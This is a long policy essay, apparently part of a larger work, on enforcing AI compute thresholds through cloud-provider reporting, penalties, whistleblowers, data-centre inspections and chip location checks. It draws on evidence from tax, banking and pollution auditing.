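US financial institutions and other businesses filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports in fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN. They also filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, which describe transactions that may involve money laundering or other crimes. The lowest compute line in the earlier table would produce at most 110,000 reports a year, about 0.5% of the number of currency reports. Even if providers reported the same customers every month, the yearly total would be at most 1.3 million.

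Investigators never open most of the currency reports. GAO found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's system to open only about 5.4% of the reports filed from 2014 to 2023. Some agencies also download the reports into their own computer systems. Agencies opened fewer than 3% of the decade's reports during 2023, counting both FinCEN's system and their own.

The volume is high partly because the government has kept the reporting threshold at $10,000 since 1972. Adjusted for inflation, the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023, which GAO estimates would have cut the number of reports by at least 90%.

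A report that nobody opens may still be somewhat useful, because a computer can search it. Agencies ran more than 63.9 million searches of the banks' reports in fiscal year 2025, nearly all through their own systems. In 66.8% of the tax-crime investigations the IRS opened that year, the main subject appeared in a currency report.

Currency reports rarely start an investigation, however. Bank filings of all kinds prompted 11.7% of the IRS's new investigations. Of those, 89.3% came from suspicious activity reports and 9.2% from currency reports, even though there are more than four times as many currency reports. Investigators also seem to find suspicious activity reports more useful to search, since they searched them 2.2 million times in the year and currency reports 1.0 million times, according to the IRS (2026).

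It is harder to say how many reports lead to convictions. GAO has recommended that the Justice Department work with other agencies on a way to produce government-wide data on investigation outcomes.

A compute report should be easier to use than a currency report. Depositing $15,000 in cash is usually legal, and the depositor normally files no declaration that investigators could check against the bank's report. With compute, the authority can check a large customer's name against the list of developers that have declared themselves. This takes little effort, though officials still have to question the customers that aren't on the list.

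### Automatic reports and reports that need judgement

A bank files a currency report whenever a cash transaction exceeds $10,000. For a suspicious activity report, someone at the bank has to decide whether a transaction looks wrong and explain why. America's Credit Unions (2025), a trade association, calls writing these explanations extremely time-consuming and complains that law enforcement gives little feedback on them. The association has an interest in lighter rules, but writing each report by hand does take time.

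Fines can make reports less useful when deciding what to report requires judgement. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts argues that banks facing heavy fines for missing a case will report transactions they barely suspect. The authority then receives so many reports that it can no longer tell which ones matter.

A simple version shows why. Suppose a report costs c to file, the fine for missing a case is F, and q is the probability that a transaction will lead to a fine if the bank doesn't report it. The bank saves money by reporting whenever

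q > c/F.

If a report costs $200 and the fine is $2 million, the bank reports anything with more than a 0.01% chance of leading to a fine if unreported. Raising the fine to $20 million lowers this threshold to 0.001%. The bank then files many more reports, and the extra ones are even less likely to reveal a crime. Takáts suggests lower fines for missed reports and a fee for each report filed, which would discourage banks from reporting everything. US policy has not followed this suggestion, and FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal year 2025 for breaches of the banking rules.

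A report triggered by a running total of compute mostly avoids this problem. The provider has nothing to judge, so a heavy fine for failing to file would produce few unnecessary reports. The US proposal of January 2024 would have been more prone to the problem, because its trigger depended on what the provider knew.

Judgement is still useful for behaviour that a fixed threshold can't catch. Banks must file a suspicious activity report if a customer seems to be breaking up transactions to stay below $10,000, and splitting them for this purpose is itself a crime under US law. A compute law could similarly forbid customers from arranging their purchases to avoid a report, and let providers report suspected cases to the authority. If Takáts is right, the fine for providers that miss such a case should be modest.

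### Records held abroad

A foreign provider would normally report to its own government, so the developer's government would need an agreement to obtain the record. Governments can exchange records on request or automatically. FinCEN received only 1,131 requests from foreign counterparts in fiscal year 2025, compared with about 26 million reports that banks and businesses filed on cash and suspicious activity. Requests also work poorly for finding unknown developers, because a government must first know whom to ask about.

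Tax authorities rely more on automatic exchange. Under the Common Reporting Standard, which more than 100 jurisdictions have adopted, banks report accounts held by residents of other countries to their own tax office. Every year, the tax office sends this information to the country where the account holder lives.

Several studies suggest that this reduces evasion. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross-Border Tax Evasion after the Common Reporting Standard*, estimate that foreign-owned deposits in offshore centres fell by a little more than a tenth. *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2024) found that Danish taxpayers brought money home and declared more foreign income. The Danish evidence is more direct, because a fall in offshore deposits may only mean that the money moved elsewhere.

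Some deposits do seem to have moved. Casi and colleagues found signs that the United States, which has not joined the standard, was attracting them. In *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, Johannesen and Zucman (2014) studied earlier treaties under which tax havens provided information on request. They found that evaders mostly responded by shifting deposits to havens that had no treaty with their home country.

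Compute is harder to move than money, because a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips and a data centre with enough power. The authority could use chip sellers' reports to identify which countries outside the agreement have that much capacity. Governments could then focus on recruiting those few countries, which would be more useful than signing up dozens with hardly any chips.

A compute agreement would also need to work faster than the tax agreement. Governments have up to nine months after the end of each year to send bank information. On that schedule, a record of compute use in January 2026 might not reach another government until September 2027. The developer could have trained and released its model more than a year before that.

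## Getting providers to report truthfully

A provider that wants to keep a customer happy, or owns part of it, could agree with the customer to leave a training run out of its report. The examples so far have mostly assumed that reports are accurate. Tax offices face the same problem when employers and employees agree to hide wages. Economists have studied when such agreements break down, and an experiment in India tested ways to make auditors more honest.

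### Why collusion is harder when many people know

Kleven, Kreiner and Saez model collusion between a firm and its employees in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (2015; final version in *Economica*, 2016). All three had worked on the Danish audit experiment.

A firm would report no wages and share the tax saved with its employees if everyone there could be relied on to keep the secret. But an employee may fall out with the boss, a new recruit may object, or a clerk may show an inspector the wrong file. Any of them could reveal the true figures, because a sizeable firm needs accurate records to run its business.

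As with the Brazilian shoppers, if N people know the truth and each has an independent chance ε of revealing it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − ε)^N. Collusion stops paying when this reaches the break-even probability, 1/(1 + θ), where θ is the penalty divided by the gain. The number of people needed is therefore

N = log(θ/(1 + θ)) / log(1 − ε).

The table uses the same invented 0.1% chance per person as the shopper example.

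| Penalty | Break-even probability | People who must know |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times the gain | 10% | 106 |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 693 |
| 2% of the gain (a $1 million fine for a $50 million gain) | 98% | 3,930 |

In the model, the government finds nothing unless somebody talks, so any other check would lower these numbers. But colleagues who fear the same boss may all stay silent. Random audits of Danish firms found less evasion in firms with more employees. This fits the model, although large firms also differ from small ones in other ways.

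### Large providers, small providers and resellers

A large firm can still cheat if few of its staff know. Kleven and colleagues consider a firm where the only employees who know about the cheating are those whose pay it misreports. The firm can safely hide the pay of only a limited number of people, and it will choose the best paid. As the firm grows, those people earn a shrinking share of its wages, so the tax office loses relatively little.

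This reassuring result doesn't apply to compute, because one customer's contract can cover an entire frontier training run. A large provider could report accurately on thousands of customers and omit that one. A smuggling case suggests that such a scheme might need only a few people. According to Avellar and Grunewald, a 2026 US indictment accuses three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive and another senior employee, of conspiring to smuggle chips to China.

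The next table applies the same 0.1% chance to different kinds of reporter. The numbers of people are also invented.

| Reporter | People who know that the report is false | Chance that at least one talks |
|---|---|---|
| Large provider, where billing, sales and data-centre staff all see the report | 500 | 39% |
| Large provider, where a few managers prepare the report | 10 | 1.0% |
| Small provider | 12 | 1.2% |
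| Reseller | 3 | 0.3% |

With a penalty nine times the gain, only the first of these would expect to lose by colluding. At a large provider, the weak point is the step between billing the customer and reporting to the authority. Hundreds of people may know how many chips a customer used, but perhaps only ten know what the company reported. At a small provider, everyone may know both, but a leak is unlikely because there are so few people.

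A reseller is the easiest provider to keep quiet, but it can't hide much compute use on its own. The cloud provider that supplies it has separate records of the chip-hours, which won't match the reseller's report if it lists too few. The reseller can more easily lie about who its customer is, because the cloud provider may never have dealt with that customer.

### Hidden wages in Norway

Bjørneby, Alstadsæter and Telle worked with the Norwegian Tax Administration to look for collusion between employers and employees (*Limits to third-party reporting*, 2021). The details below come from their 2018 working paper, *Collusive Tax Evasion by Employers and Employees*.

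As in Denmark, the Norwegian tax office fills in employees' returns from their employers' reports. If an employer pays part of a wage in cash and doesn't report it, the employee can keep it hidden by leaving the return uncorrected. Employers normally have a reason to report wages, because reported wages reduce their taxable profit. But in 2014 the combined taxes on a wage could reach 47.2%, while the tax on profit was 27%, so an employer and employee could gain together by hiding part of the wage.

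Undeclared work is hard for inspectors to prove. In a series of Danish inspections in 2004, a third of the unregistered workers claimed it was their first day on the job. From 2014, Norway therefore required restaurants, hairdressers, beauticians and car-repair businesses to keep a daily register of everyone at work.

The experiment covered 2,462 firms in the Oslo region. The tax administration sorted them into 12 groups by trade, size and suspected risk, then randomly chose 923 for unannounced visits. Inspectors compared each firm's register with the people they found at work. A firm without a proper register had to pay about €1,000, plus €200 for each person missing from it.

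Excluding the largest tenth, firms assigned to a visit later reported 18% more wages and 22% more employees than the control group. Both effects are barely statistically significant, so their true size is uncertain. The effect of an actual visit was probably larger, because inspectors visited only about half of the firms assigned to one.

The increase was largest in the smallest firms, as the collusion model predicts, although the differences between firm sizes could be due to chance. The tax office could not have found these wages by matching employers' reports with employees' returns, because both left them out. Similarly, a compute authority that only compares a provider's report with the developer's declaration will miss a run that both have agreed to hide.

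A later test covered a wider range of Norwegian firms in labour-intensive industries. Lange (2025), in *Hard versus Soft Intervention*, found that 1,974 random audits in 2018 raised the payroll tax that firms paid by 13.2%, even though the tax administration had told the firms about the audits beforehand. Letters listing employers' duties raised it by 1.8%. Each audit took three to five days of work, while the letters cost almost nothing. A tax office with tens of thousands of employers may have to rely largely on letters, but a compute authority could probably audit every large provider.

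### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Providers may also misreport because they are reporting on their own customers. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year field experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) changed how auditors were assigned and paid for a treatment group of plants, and added back-checks, which are repeat measurements to check the auditors' readings.

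Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. The new arrangement made auditors more truthful and greatly reduced the share of plants that they falsely reported as compliant. Duflo and colleagues also found that the plants then cut their pollution. This result matters most for deterrence, because the plants changed their behaviour once they could no longer count on a favourable report. But the changes to the audit system were introduced together, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed.

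A cloud provider is in much the same position as the old Gujarat auditors, since the developer chooses and pays it. An authority can't copy the whole remedy, because it can hardly tell a developer which cloud to rent from, but it can choose who audits the provider and check the provider's figures itself.

The Gujarat readings also suggest that the authority should ask for the underlying logs when a provider reports several large customers just below the compute threshold. The customers may have deliberately stayed below it, as some Spanish firms did with their revenue, or the provider may have adjusted the figures for them.

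### Providers that depend on a developer

Microsoft, Amazon and Google have invested in their customers, and providers that do so are tied to those customers more closely than the Gujarat auditors were to the plants they audited. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that close relationships between cloud and AI companies had already led to inquiries by competition authorities in the US and the UK.

A provider's income from a developer may influence it more than its shares in that developer do. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. A provider that keeps 20% of that as profit would lose $28 million if the developer left. In the earlier example, a 20% stake in the developer would bring the provider only $10 million from the evasion.

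The developer's threat to leave works only if it can go to a provider that won't report it. If every provider with enough chips has to report, an honest one has much less reason to fear losing the developer's business. Wide coverage therefore also makes each report more reliable.

A provider's incentive to report truthfully also depends on its size. For Amazon or Microsoft, $140 million is a small part of revenue, and a scandal over a false report could cost far more in other business. For a small cloud company, it could be most of the year's revenue. Some providers also have mixed interests. Google has invested in Anthropic and competes with it, so it might gain from Anthropic's success but has little reason to help it avoid rules that Google itself has to follow.

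The authority could require providers to declare each year what share they own of every large customer and how much of their revenue comes from it. It could then check the most dependent providers more often. A list of risky relationships written into law, by contrast, would soon be out of date, because ownership stakes change whenever a developer sells new shares.

### Penalties for missing and false reports

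Penalties address the case where a provider knows the truth and would profit from hiding it. Suppose a provider would gain $38 million from a false report, the sum of the two amounts above, and would lose that gain if caught. If the chance of detection is q, the fine must exceed

$38 million × (1 − q)/q.

With a 10% chance of detection, this is $342 million. With a 50% chance, it is $38 million.

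The fine for filing nothing should be at least as high as the fine for a false report, or a dishonest provider will not file. Providers that promptly correct an honest mistake should pay little or nothing, so that they aren't afraid to report it.

A small provider or reseller may not be able to pay a large fine. Norwegian law deals with this partly by holding individuals responsible, so the board, the director or the person who made the payments may face punishment if a firm misreports wages. Kleven and colleagues also cite a theoretical model by Crocker and Slemrod in which penalties on managers reduce evasion more than penalties on shareholders do. A compute law could require a named executive to sign each report and be liable for any deliberate falsehoods in it.

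Heavy penalties can also sustain collusion by making it more costly to break, according to theoretical work by Boadway, Marceau and Mongrain that Bjørneby and colleagues cite. The authority could weaken this effect by offering a much lower penalty to the provider or the developer, whichever confesses first.

### Random back-checks

Back-checks are meant to catch reports that look complete but contain false figures. An authority that checked the chip-hours of some customers listed in a provider's report would find understated use, but it could not find customers the provider had left out.

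The authority should instead sample from all the provider's chip-hours, including those it describes as idle or used internally. At a provider with 100,000 chips, a hidden run of 32,000 H100s for 90 days uses about 8% of the year's chip-hours. If the authority picks 40 chip-hours at random and asks who used each one, there is a 96% chance that at least one belongs to the hidden run.

The provider would then have to lie about that chip-hour. If it names another customer, the authority can ask that customer to confirm. If it says the chip was idle, its power or network logs may contradict it. Claims of internal use are harder to test, because no outside customer can confirm or deny them.

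The chances of finding a run are lower at larger providers. If the provider has a million chips, the same run takes up less than 1% of its chip-hours, and the authority would need to sample about 400 of them to have the same chance. Computers could do much of this work if the provider kept its logs in a standard format.

### Auditors whom the provider doesn't choose

Checking logs properly requires people who understand how a cloud company allocates its chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that accredited private auditors could do some of this work by comparing a provider's billing records with its allocation logs and usage data, though no accreditation system exists yet. They acknowledge that most of their proposed checks rely to some degree on documents that the company provides and could falsify.

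If providers chose and paid these auditors, an auditor who wanted to be hired again would have a reason to be lenient, as in Gujarat. The authority could instead assign the auditors and pay them a fixed fee from a charge on all providers. Its own staff should also repeat some audits, so that a careless or dishonest auditor risks being caught.

Auditors might still be lenient if they hoped to sell other services to the provider. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would be valuable clients for almost any accounting or security firm. The authority could refuse to accredit firms that do other work for the providers they audit, but it might then struggle to find enough auditors with the right skills.

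### Protection and rewards for whistleblowers

Auditors may find nothing wrong if a provider and a developer have agreed on a consistent set of false records. Whistleblowers are most useful in such cases, because they can tell the authority which records are false and where to find the real ones.

Legal protection can make people more willing to disclose wrongdoing. If it raised each person's chance of doing so from 0.1% to 1%, the chance that at least one of ten managers would come forward would rise from 1% to almost 10%. California's special whistleblower protections mainly cover safety staff at AI developers, so a reporting law would need its own protections for cloud engineers, billing staff and contractors. It should also protect former employees, who no longer risk losing their jobs by disclosing.

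Rewards could have a stronger effect. In another version of their model, Kleven and colleagues give whistleblowers a share δ of the unpaid tax and fines that the government recovers. Employees stay silent only if each gains at least as much from the evasion as from the reward, which is impossible if more than 1/δ employees know about it. With a reward of 15%, collusion among seven or more people would break down. The US tax authority has offered 15% to 30% in cases involving more than $2 million of evaded tax.

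For compute, the reward would have to come from the fine, since there is no unpaid tax to recover. If the fine is $1 million, a 15% reward is $150,000. A developer that gained $50 million could pay ten insiders that much to keep quiet and spend only $1.5 million. If the fine is $450 million, the reward is $67.5 million, and matching it for even one insider would cost more than the developer gained. The reward would also have to make up for the insider's lost career and angry colleagues.

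Staff can reveal a false report only if they know what it says. The law could require providers to show each report to the people who manage the customer's account and cluster. At a large provider, this could raise the number of people who would notice a training run missing from the report from ten to several hundred.

### Automatic export of billing data

Automatic reporting would give a few managers less opportunity to change the figures between the bill and the report. It would also prevent late or forgotten reports. Bjørneby and colleagues mention a similar measure for shops. Many countries require certified cash registers that record every sale in real time, which makes it harder to keep a second set of books for the tax office.

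A provider's billing system could send the authority a daily count of each large customer's chip-hours. The system would keep the original figure whenever someone corrected it, so the authority could see what had changed. To hide a customer, managers would have to tamper with the billing system, and they would risk sending the customer the wrong bill.

The export wouldn't need to identify customers below the reporting threshold. It could combine them into a single total and list idle chips and internal use separately, so that the figures add up to the provider's capacity. The authority would have to test the software that sorts customers into these groups, since a small change to the software could hide a large customer.

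Automatic export can't correct false information entered at the start. A provider could register the customer under another company's name, or record the chips as idle and charge the developer for something else. Back-checks and whistleblowers would still be needed to find such arrangements. When a company trains on its own chips, there may be no bill to export, only an internal record that no customer has reason to dispute.

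## Announced inspections and monitoring of data centres

An inspector who enters a data centre can count its chips, regardless of who sold them or whether anyone rents them. Inspection is therefore the obvious way to check developers that train on their own chips, which accounted for about half of the compute that the five leading developers used at the end of 2025. Developers must know about inspections to be deterred by them, but if they know too much, they can prepare for each visit.

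### The case for visiting

Inspections need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could start them immediately, with inspectors counting chips and installing security cameras to make sure the chips aren't moved. They think such access can often replace technical methods that aren't ready yet. They mainly discuss agreements between states, where inspectors need the host country's consent. A government that inspects companies on its own territory can instead give its inspectors a legal right of entry.

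Inspectors also don't always need a seller's records. Avellar and Grunewald point out that inspectors can confirm that the right chips are in a data centre only if they have a list of what should be there. Export controls need such a list because the concern is that chips have gone missing, but with a compute threshold the concern is often that a developer has more chips than it admits. If an operator has declared 5,000 H100s and inspectors find 40,000, they have found the problem without a seller's help. They could also find smuggled chips, chips a company designed for itself, or chips it bought before any reporting rule existed.

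### Announcing that inspectors will come, but not when

In the US, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) penalises counties whose air contains too many small particles. Many monitoring sites measure the air only one day in six to save money, and the EPA publishes the dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these sites.

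The air was 1.6% more polluted on unmonitored days, which is similar to the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was over 7% when pollution in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and almost zero when the air had recently been clean. It disappeared after a monitor closed, and sites that measured every day had no gap. City governments seem to have contributed to the gap, since they were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue a warning asking residents to cut pollution.

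The gap around sites that measured one day in three was less than 0.3% and could easily have been zero. More frequent checks may therefore prevent much of this behaviour. However, the EPA didn't assign schedules to sites at random, and Zou still found a response at some of the sites that measured every third day.

A developer controls its chips far more than a county controls its air, so it could respond much more strongly to a known inspection date. It couldn't easily remove 32,000 H100s, which fill about 4,000 servers, but it could save its model and stop training within minutes. Pausing a run for a week-long inspection would leave about $11 million of chip time unused, at $2 per chip-hour, but the developer could avoid most of that loss by using the chips to serve customers until the inspectors left.

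Advance notice of inspections matters much less when inspectors are counting chips than when they are checking what the chips are doing. Suppose inspectors can recognise training only while it is running. If they came every 13 weeks, a developer could fit a 90-day run between two visits. If they came on four random days a year, there would be a 68% chance that at least one visit fell during the run (1 − (275/365)^4). Even then, staff could stop the run while the inspectors were signing in.

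Continuous monitoring removes the gaps between inspections only if the operator can't switch it off. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 US air monitors for strategic shutdowns and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. A compute authority should treat a power meter or location tracker that stops working as a reason to inspect the site.

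### Checking chips in person and by video

BIS already makes some visits abroad, called end-use checks, to confirm that exported goods are where they should be and with the right buyer. Avellar and Grunewald describe how such a visit could work for AI chips. The company first sends its inventory, with serial numbers and a map of the racks. Inspectors then choose a random sample of chips, compare their serial numbers with the inventory and photograph them.

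Inspectors should check that the equipment works, not just check its serial numbers. The 2026 Super Micro indictment alleges that the accused deceived inspectors by using non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial numbers. A stronger test is to switch on a chip and have it prove its identity with a secret cryptographic key stored inside it, a process called attestation.

The table gives Avellar and Grunewald's ratings of the methods that could be ready in about a year.

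| Method | Effectiveness | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Not invasive | Companies can forge documents |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Takes a lot of staff time |
| Video from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup only | An operator could substitute AI-generated video |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Staff on site control the camera |
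| Random requests to return a chip | High | Relatively invasive | Needs a register of chips and their owners |
| Location check by signal delay | High | Not invasive | Works only once the chip is installed and connected |
| Audit of the compute a cloud provider supplied | Medium | Relatively invasive | Relies on the provider's records |

The ratings reflect the researchers' judgement, not tests. "High" means that a method is hard to evade, even for buyers linked to a state. The ratings concern export violations, so the highly rated methods show where a chip is, not what it has computed. Only the audit of cloud providers, rated medium, measures the quantity that a compute threshold depends on.

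Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake. Auditors can make faking harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Each fixed camera should be in view of another, so that anyone who tampers with one is recorded.

In a return request, the authority picks a chip's serial number at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby office, such as a US embassy, for inspection. A chip smuggled to another country is unlikely to arrive in time. The disruption would be small, since data centres already replace faulty chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which about 0.45% needed replacing each year.

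### Locating chips by signal delay

For a location check, a trusted server at a known place sends a message to a chip, and the chip replies using its secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes no more than 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location.

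Avellar and Grunewald report estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. If the scheme covered a million chips, the servers would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year, far less than sending an inspector.

An operator can make a chip seem further away by delaying its replies. It may also be able to make the chip seem closer than it is by using an unusually fast connection. Scher and Thiergart consider theft of the secret key the main security problem, because anyone who has the key can answer from somewhere else.

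Location data could help enforce a compute threshold by showing where large numbers of chips are concentrated. If 32,000 registered H100s all respond to location checks from one site where nobody has declared a large model, the authority knows where to send inspectors. But the data would not include chips that never respond, perhaps because their makers didn't include the feature.

### Power meters, satellites and logs

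BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, according to Ansari. At their rated power, 32,000 H100 chips would use about 540,000 kilowatt-hours a day, not counting cooling.

A power meter would almost certainly detect a load of that size, but Ansari notes that climate simulations, molecular modelling and financial calculations can look similar to AI training. In April 2026, Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies such work as training. The study by Kimpson, Baker and Graham used only simulated readings.

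Infrared images can reveal the heat from an undeclared data centre, but Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. A developer can make its chips harder to detect from above by splitting them among several buildings. Seven sites with 5,000 H100s each could together perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and each site would need only about 3.5 megawatts, excluding cooling. Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain passes through only a few companies.

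The history of nuclear inspection also shows the danger of looking only at declared sites. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on routine inspections of particular facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. It later began using a much broader range of information about each country.

Inspectors need logs to learn what chips did before a visit. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the operator records what each chip did and inspectors rerun some of the recorded work to check that the results match. The operator then has to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, so an operator with 100,000 H100s would have to account for more than 92% of the year's chip-hours to rule one out. An operator with a million H100s would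 have to account for more than 99.2%.

That would be difficult for the largest developers, even if they were honest. Inspectors would also need a computer that both sides trust with the developer's code and data. This may be easier to arrange between a company and its own government than between rival states, but it would still be far more intrusive than reporting the chip-hours billed to a customer.

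A tamper-proof meter on the chip could count operations directly. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that such meters would take another four years to become widespread. The counters in today's chips are for debugging and aren't secure enough to rely on if the operator is trying to cheat.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring some of these methods for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders had agreed by early December to include the act in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

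*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. This could be a periodic audit at the data centre, a periodic statement from a trusted company that it still has all its chips, or a check that uses signal delay to estimate a chip's location. The department would be allowed, but not required, to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user.

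Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits don't have to be random or at short notice. The air-quality evidence supports this objection. The wording doesn't rule out random visits, though, so the department could still require them.

In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

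Nvidia has since announced that cloud companies outside the US that specialise in AI chips must install Fleet Intelligence, its software for identifying and locating chips during BIS inspections. It also plans to inspect chips in person after delivery. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The world total was equivalent to at least 12 million H100s at the end of 2025. Nvidia has not said what it will do to customers that refuse. Like the auditors in Gujarat, it earns money from the customers it would be checking.

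The June text does not apply to chips in the United States, so the Act would do little to reveal an American developer's undeclared training run there. The Act could still lead to inspection methods, location software and perhaps a chip register that a later law could use for domestic compute.

### How many inspections BIS could afford

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees to carry out the committee's version of the bill. They would each cost about $240,000 per year, for a total of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would write rules, process licences, find unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate doesn't mention staff to inspect data centres, so exporters and their customers would probably have to arrange most of the checks.

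The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully make up for the agency's lack of resources, and they describe its technology as outdated.

Visits to the largest data centres would take up a small part of that budget. If three inspectors spent two weeks on each visit, including preparation and the report, their pay would come to about $28,000 per visit, at $240,000 per person per year. Visiting 200 data centres once a year would cost about $5.5 million, and visiting each four times a year about $22 million, or 5% of the requested budget. Travel and equipment would add to this.

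If inspectors visit four times a year on random dates, there is a 68% chance that at least one visit falls during a 90-day run. If they recognise 80% of the runs they encounter, the chance of detection is about 54%. This is lower than the 73% for reports in the earlier example, but well above the 10% needed to deter the developer in that example. So inspections could deter evasion at known sites, provided the developer can't hide the run when inspectors arrive. But the authority would need more than 90 inspectors for this schedule, and recruiting people who understand AI clusters may be harder than funding their salaries.

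### Reports and monitoring compared

| | Reports from chip sellers and cloud providers | Inspections and other monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the authority | About $1,000 in pay for an official to spend a day on one customer | About $28,000 in pay per visit; a few dollars per chip each year for location checks |
| Coverage | All customers of the firms that must report, but little about how owners use their chips | Sites that the authority knows about and can enter, including owner-operated ones |
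| Speed | Daily to quarterly, depending on the rule | Immediate during a visit, but months may pass between visits; almost immediate for location checks |
| What it can prove | Who bought chips or rented chip-hours, and how many | Which chips are present and working; past use only with reliable logs |
| Main ways to evade it | Use an unreported supplier, or collude on a false report | Use a hidden site, or stop training before inspectors see it |

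An air-monitoring site that measured every day cost about $41,000 a year, compared with $21,000 for one that measured one day in six, according to EPA figures that Zou cites. Daily measurement cost only twice as much because a large part of the expense did not depend on how often the site took measurements. The cost of data-centre visits probably rises more steeply with frequency, since inspectors have to travel to the site and examine it each time. Cloud reports are more like air monitoring, because once a provider has built the reporting system, sending the figures daily should cost little more than sending them monthly.

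Neither provider reports nor inspections alone can prove that a developer crossed a compute threshold. Reports don't show how much compute went into one model, and an inspector may find 40,000 chips training a model but not know how long they have been training it. When a report gives the amount of compute, an inspection can add evidence of what it was used for.

### Combining reports with inspections

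Inspectors can use a mismatch in the reports to choose which site to visit, much as sales reports narrowed the inspectors' list in the earlier example. The reports also give them a delivery date and a number of chips to ask about when they arrive.

Random inspections are still necessary, because comparing reports with declarations cannot expose a false report that matches a false declaration. Inspections also help the authority judge how reliable the reports are. If inspectors visit 20 random sites and find that every report is accurate, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of all reports are false. After 60 accurate reports, that figure falls to about 5%. This is only moderately reassuring, because a single false report could hide a frontier model.

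Reports also let the authority concentrate its visits on owner-operated sites. Suppose 60 sites are large enough for a frontier training run, half of them rented and half owner-operated, and the authority can make 12 visits a year. Assume again that inspectors detect 80% of breaches at the sites they visit, and that reports have a 73% chance of exposing a breach on rented chips.

| Use of the 12 visits | Chance of detection at a rented site | Chance of detection at an owner-operated site |
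|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly, no reports | 16% | 16% |
| Spread evenly, with reports on rentals | 77% | 16% |
| Three to rented and nine to owner-operated sites, with reports on rentals | 75% | 24% |

Moving three visits to owner-operated sites lowers the chance of detection at rented sites by only two percentage points and raises it at owner-operated sites by eight, from 16% to 24%. With a $450 million penalty, inspections can then deter violations worth up to about $142 million at an owner-operated site, compared with about $86 million before.

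The authority should publish how many random visits it makes and state that it will investigate every unexplained mismatch, but keep the dates and places of visits secret. If a mismatch involves rented chips, the authority can safely write to the developer before visiting, because the provider has its own copy of the logs. If the developer runs its own chips, it may hold the only copy and could change it after receiving a letter, so the authority should visit first and ask for an explanation on site.
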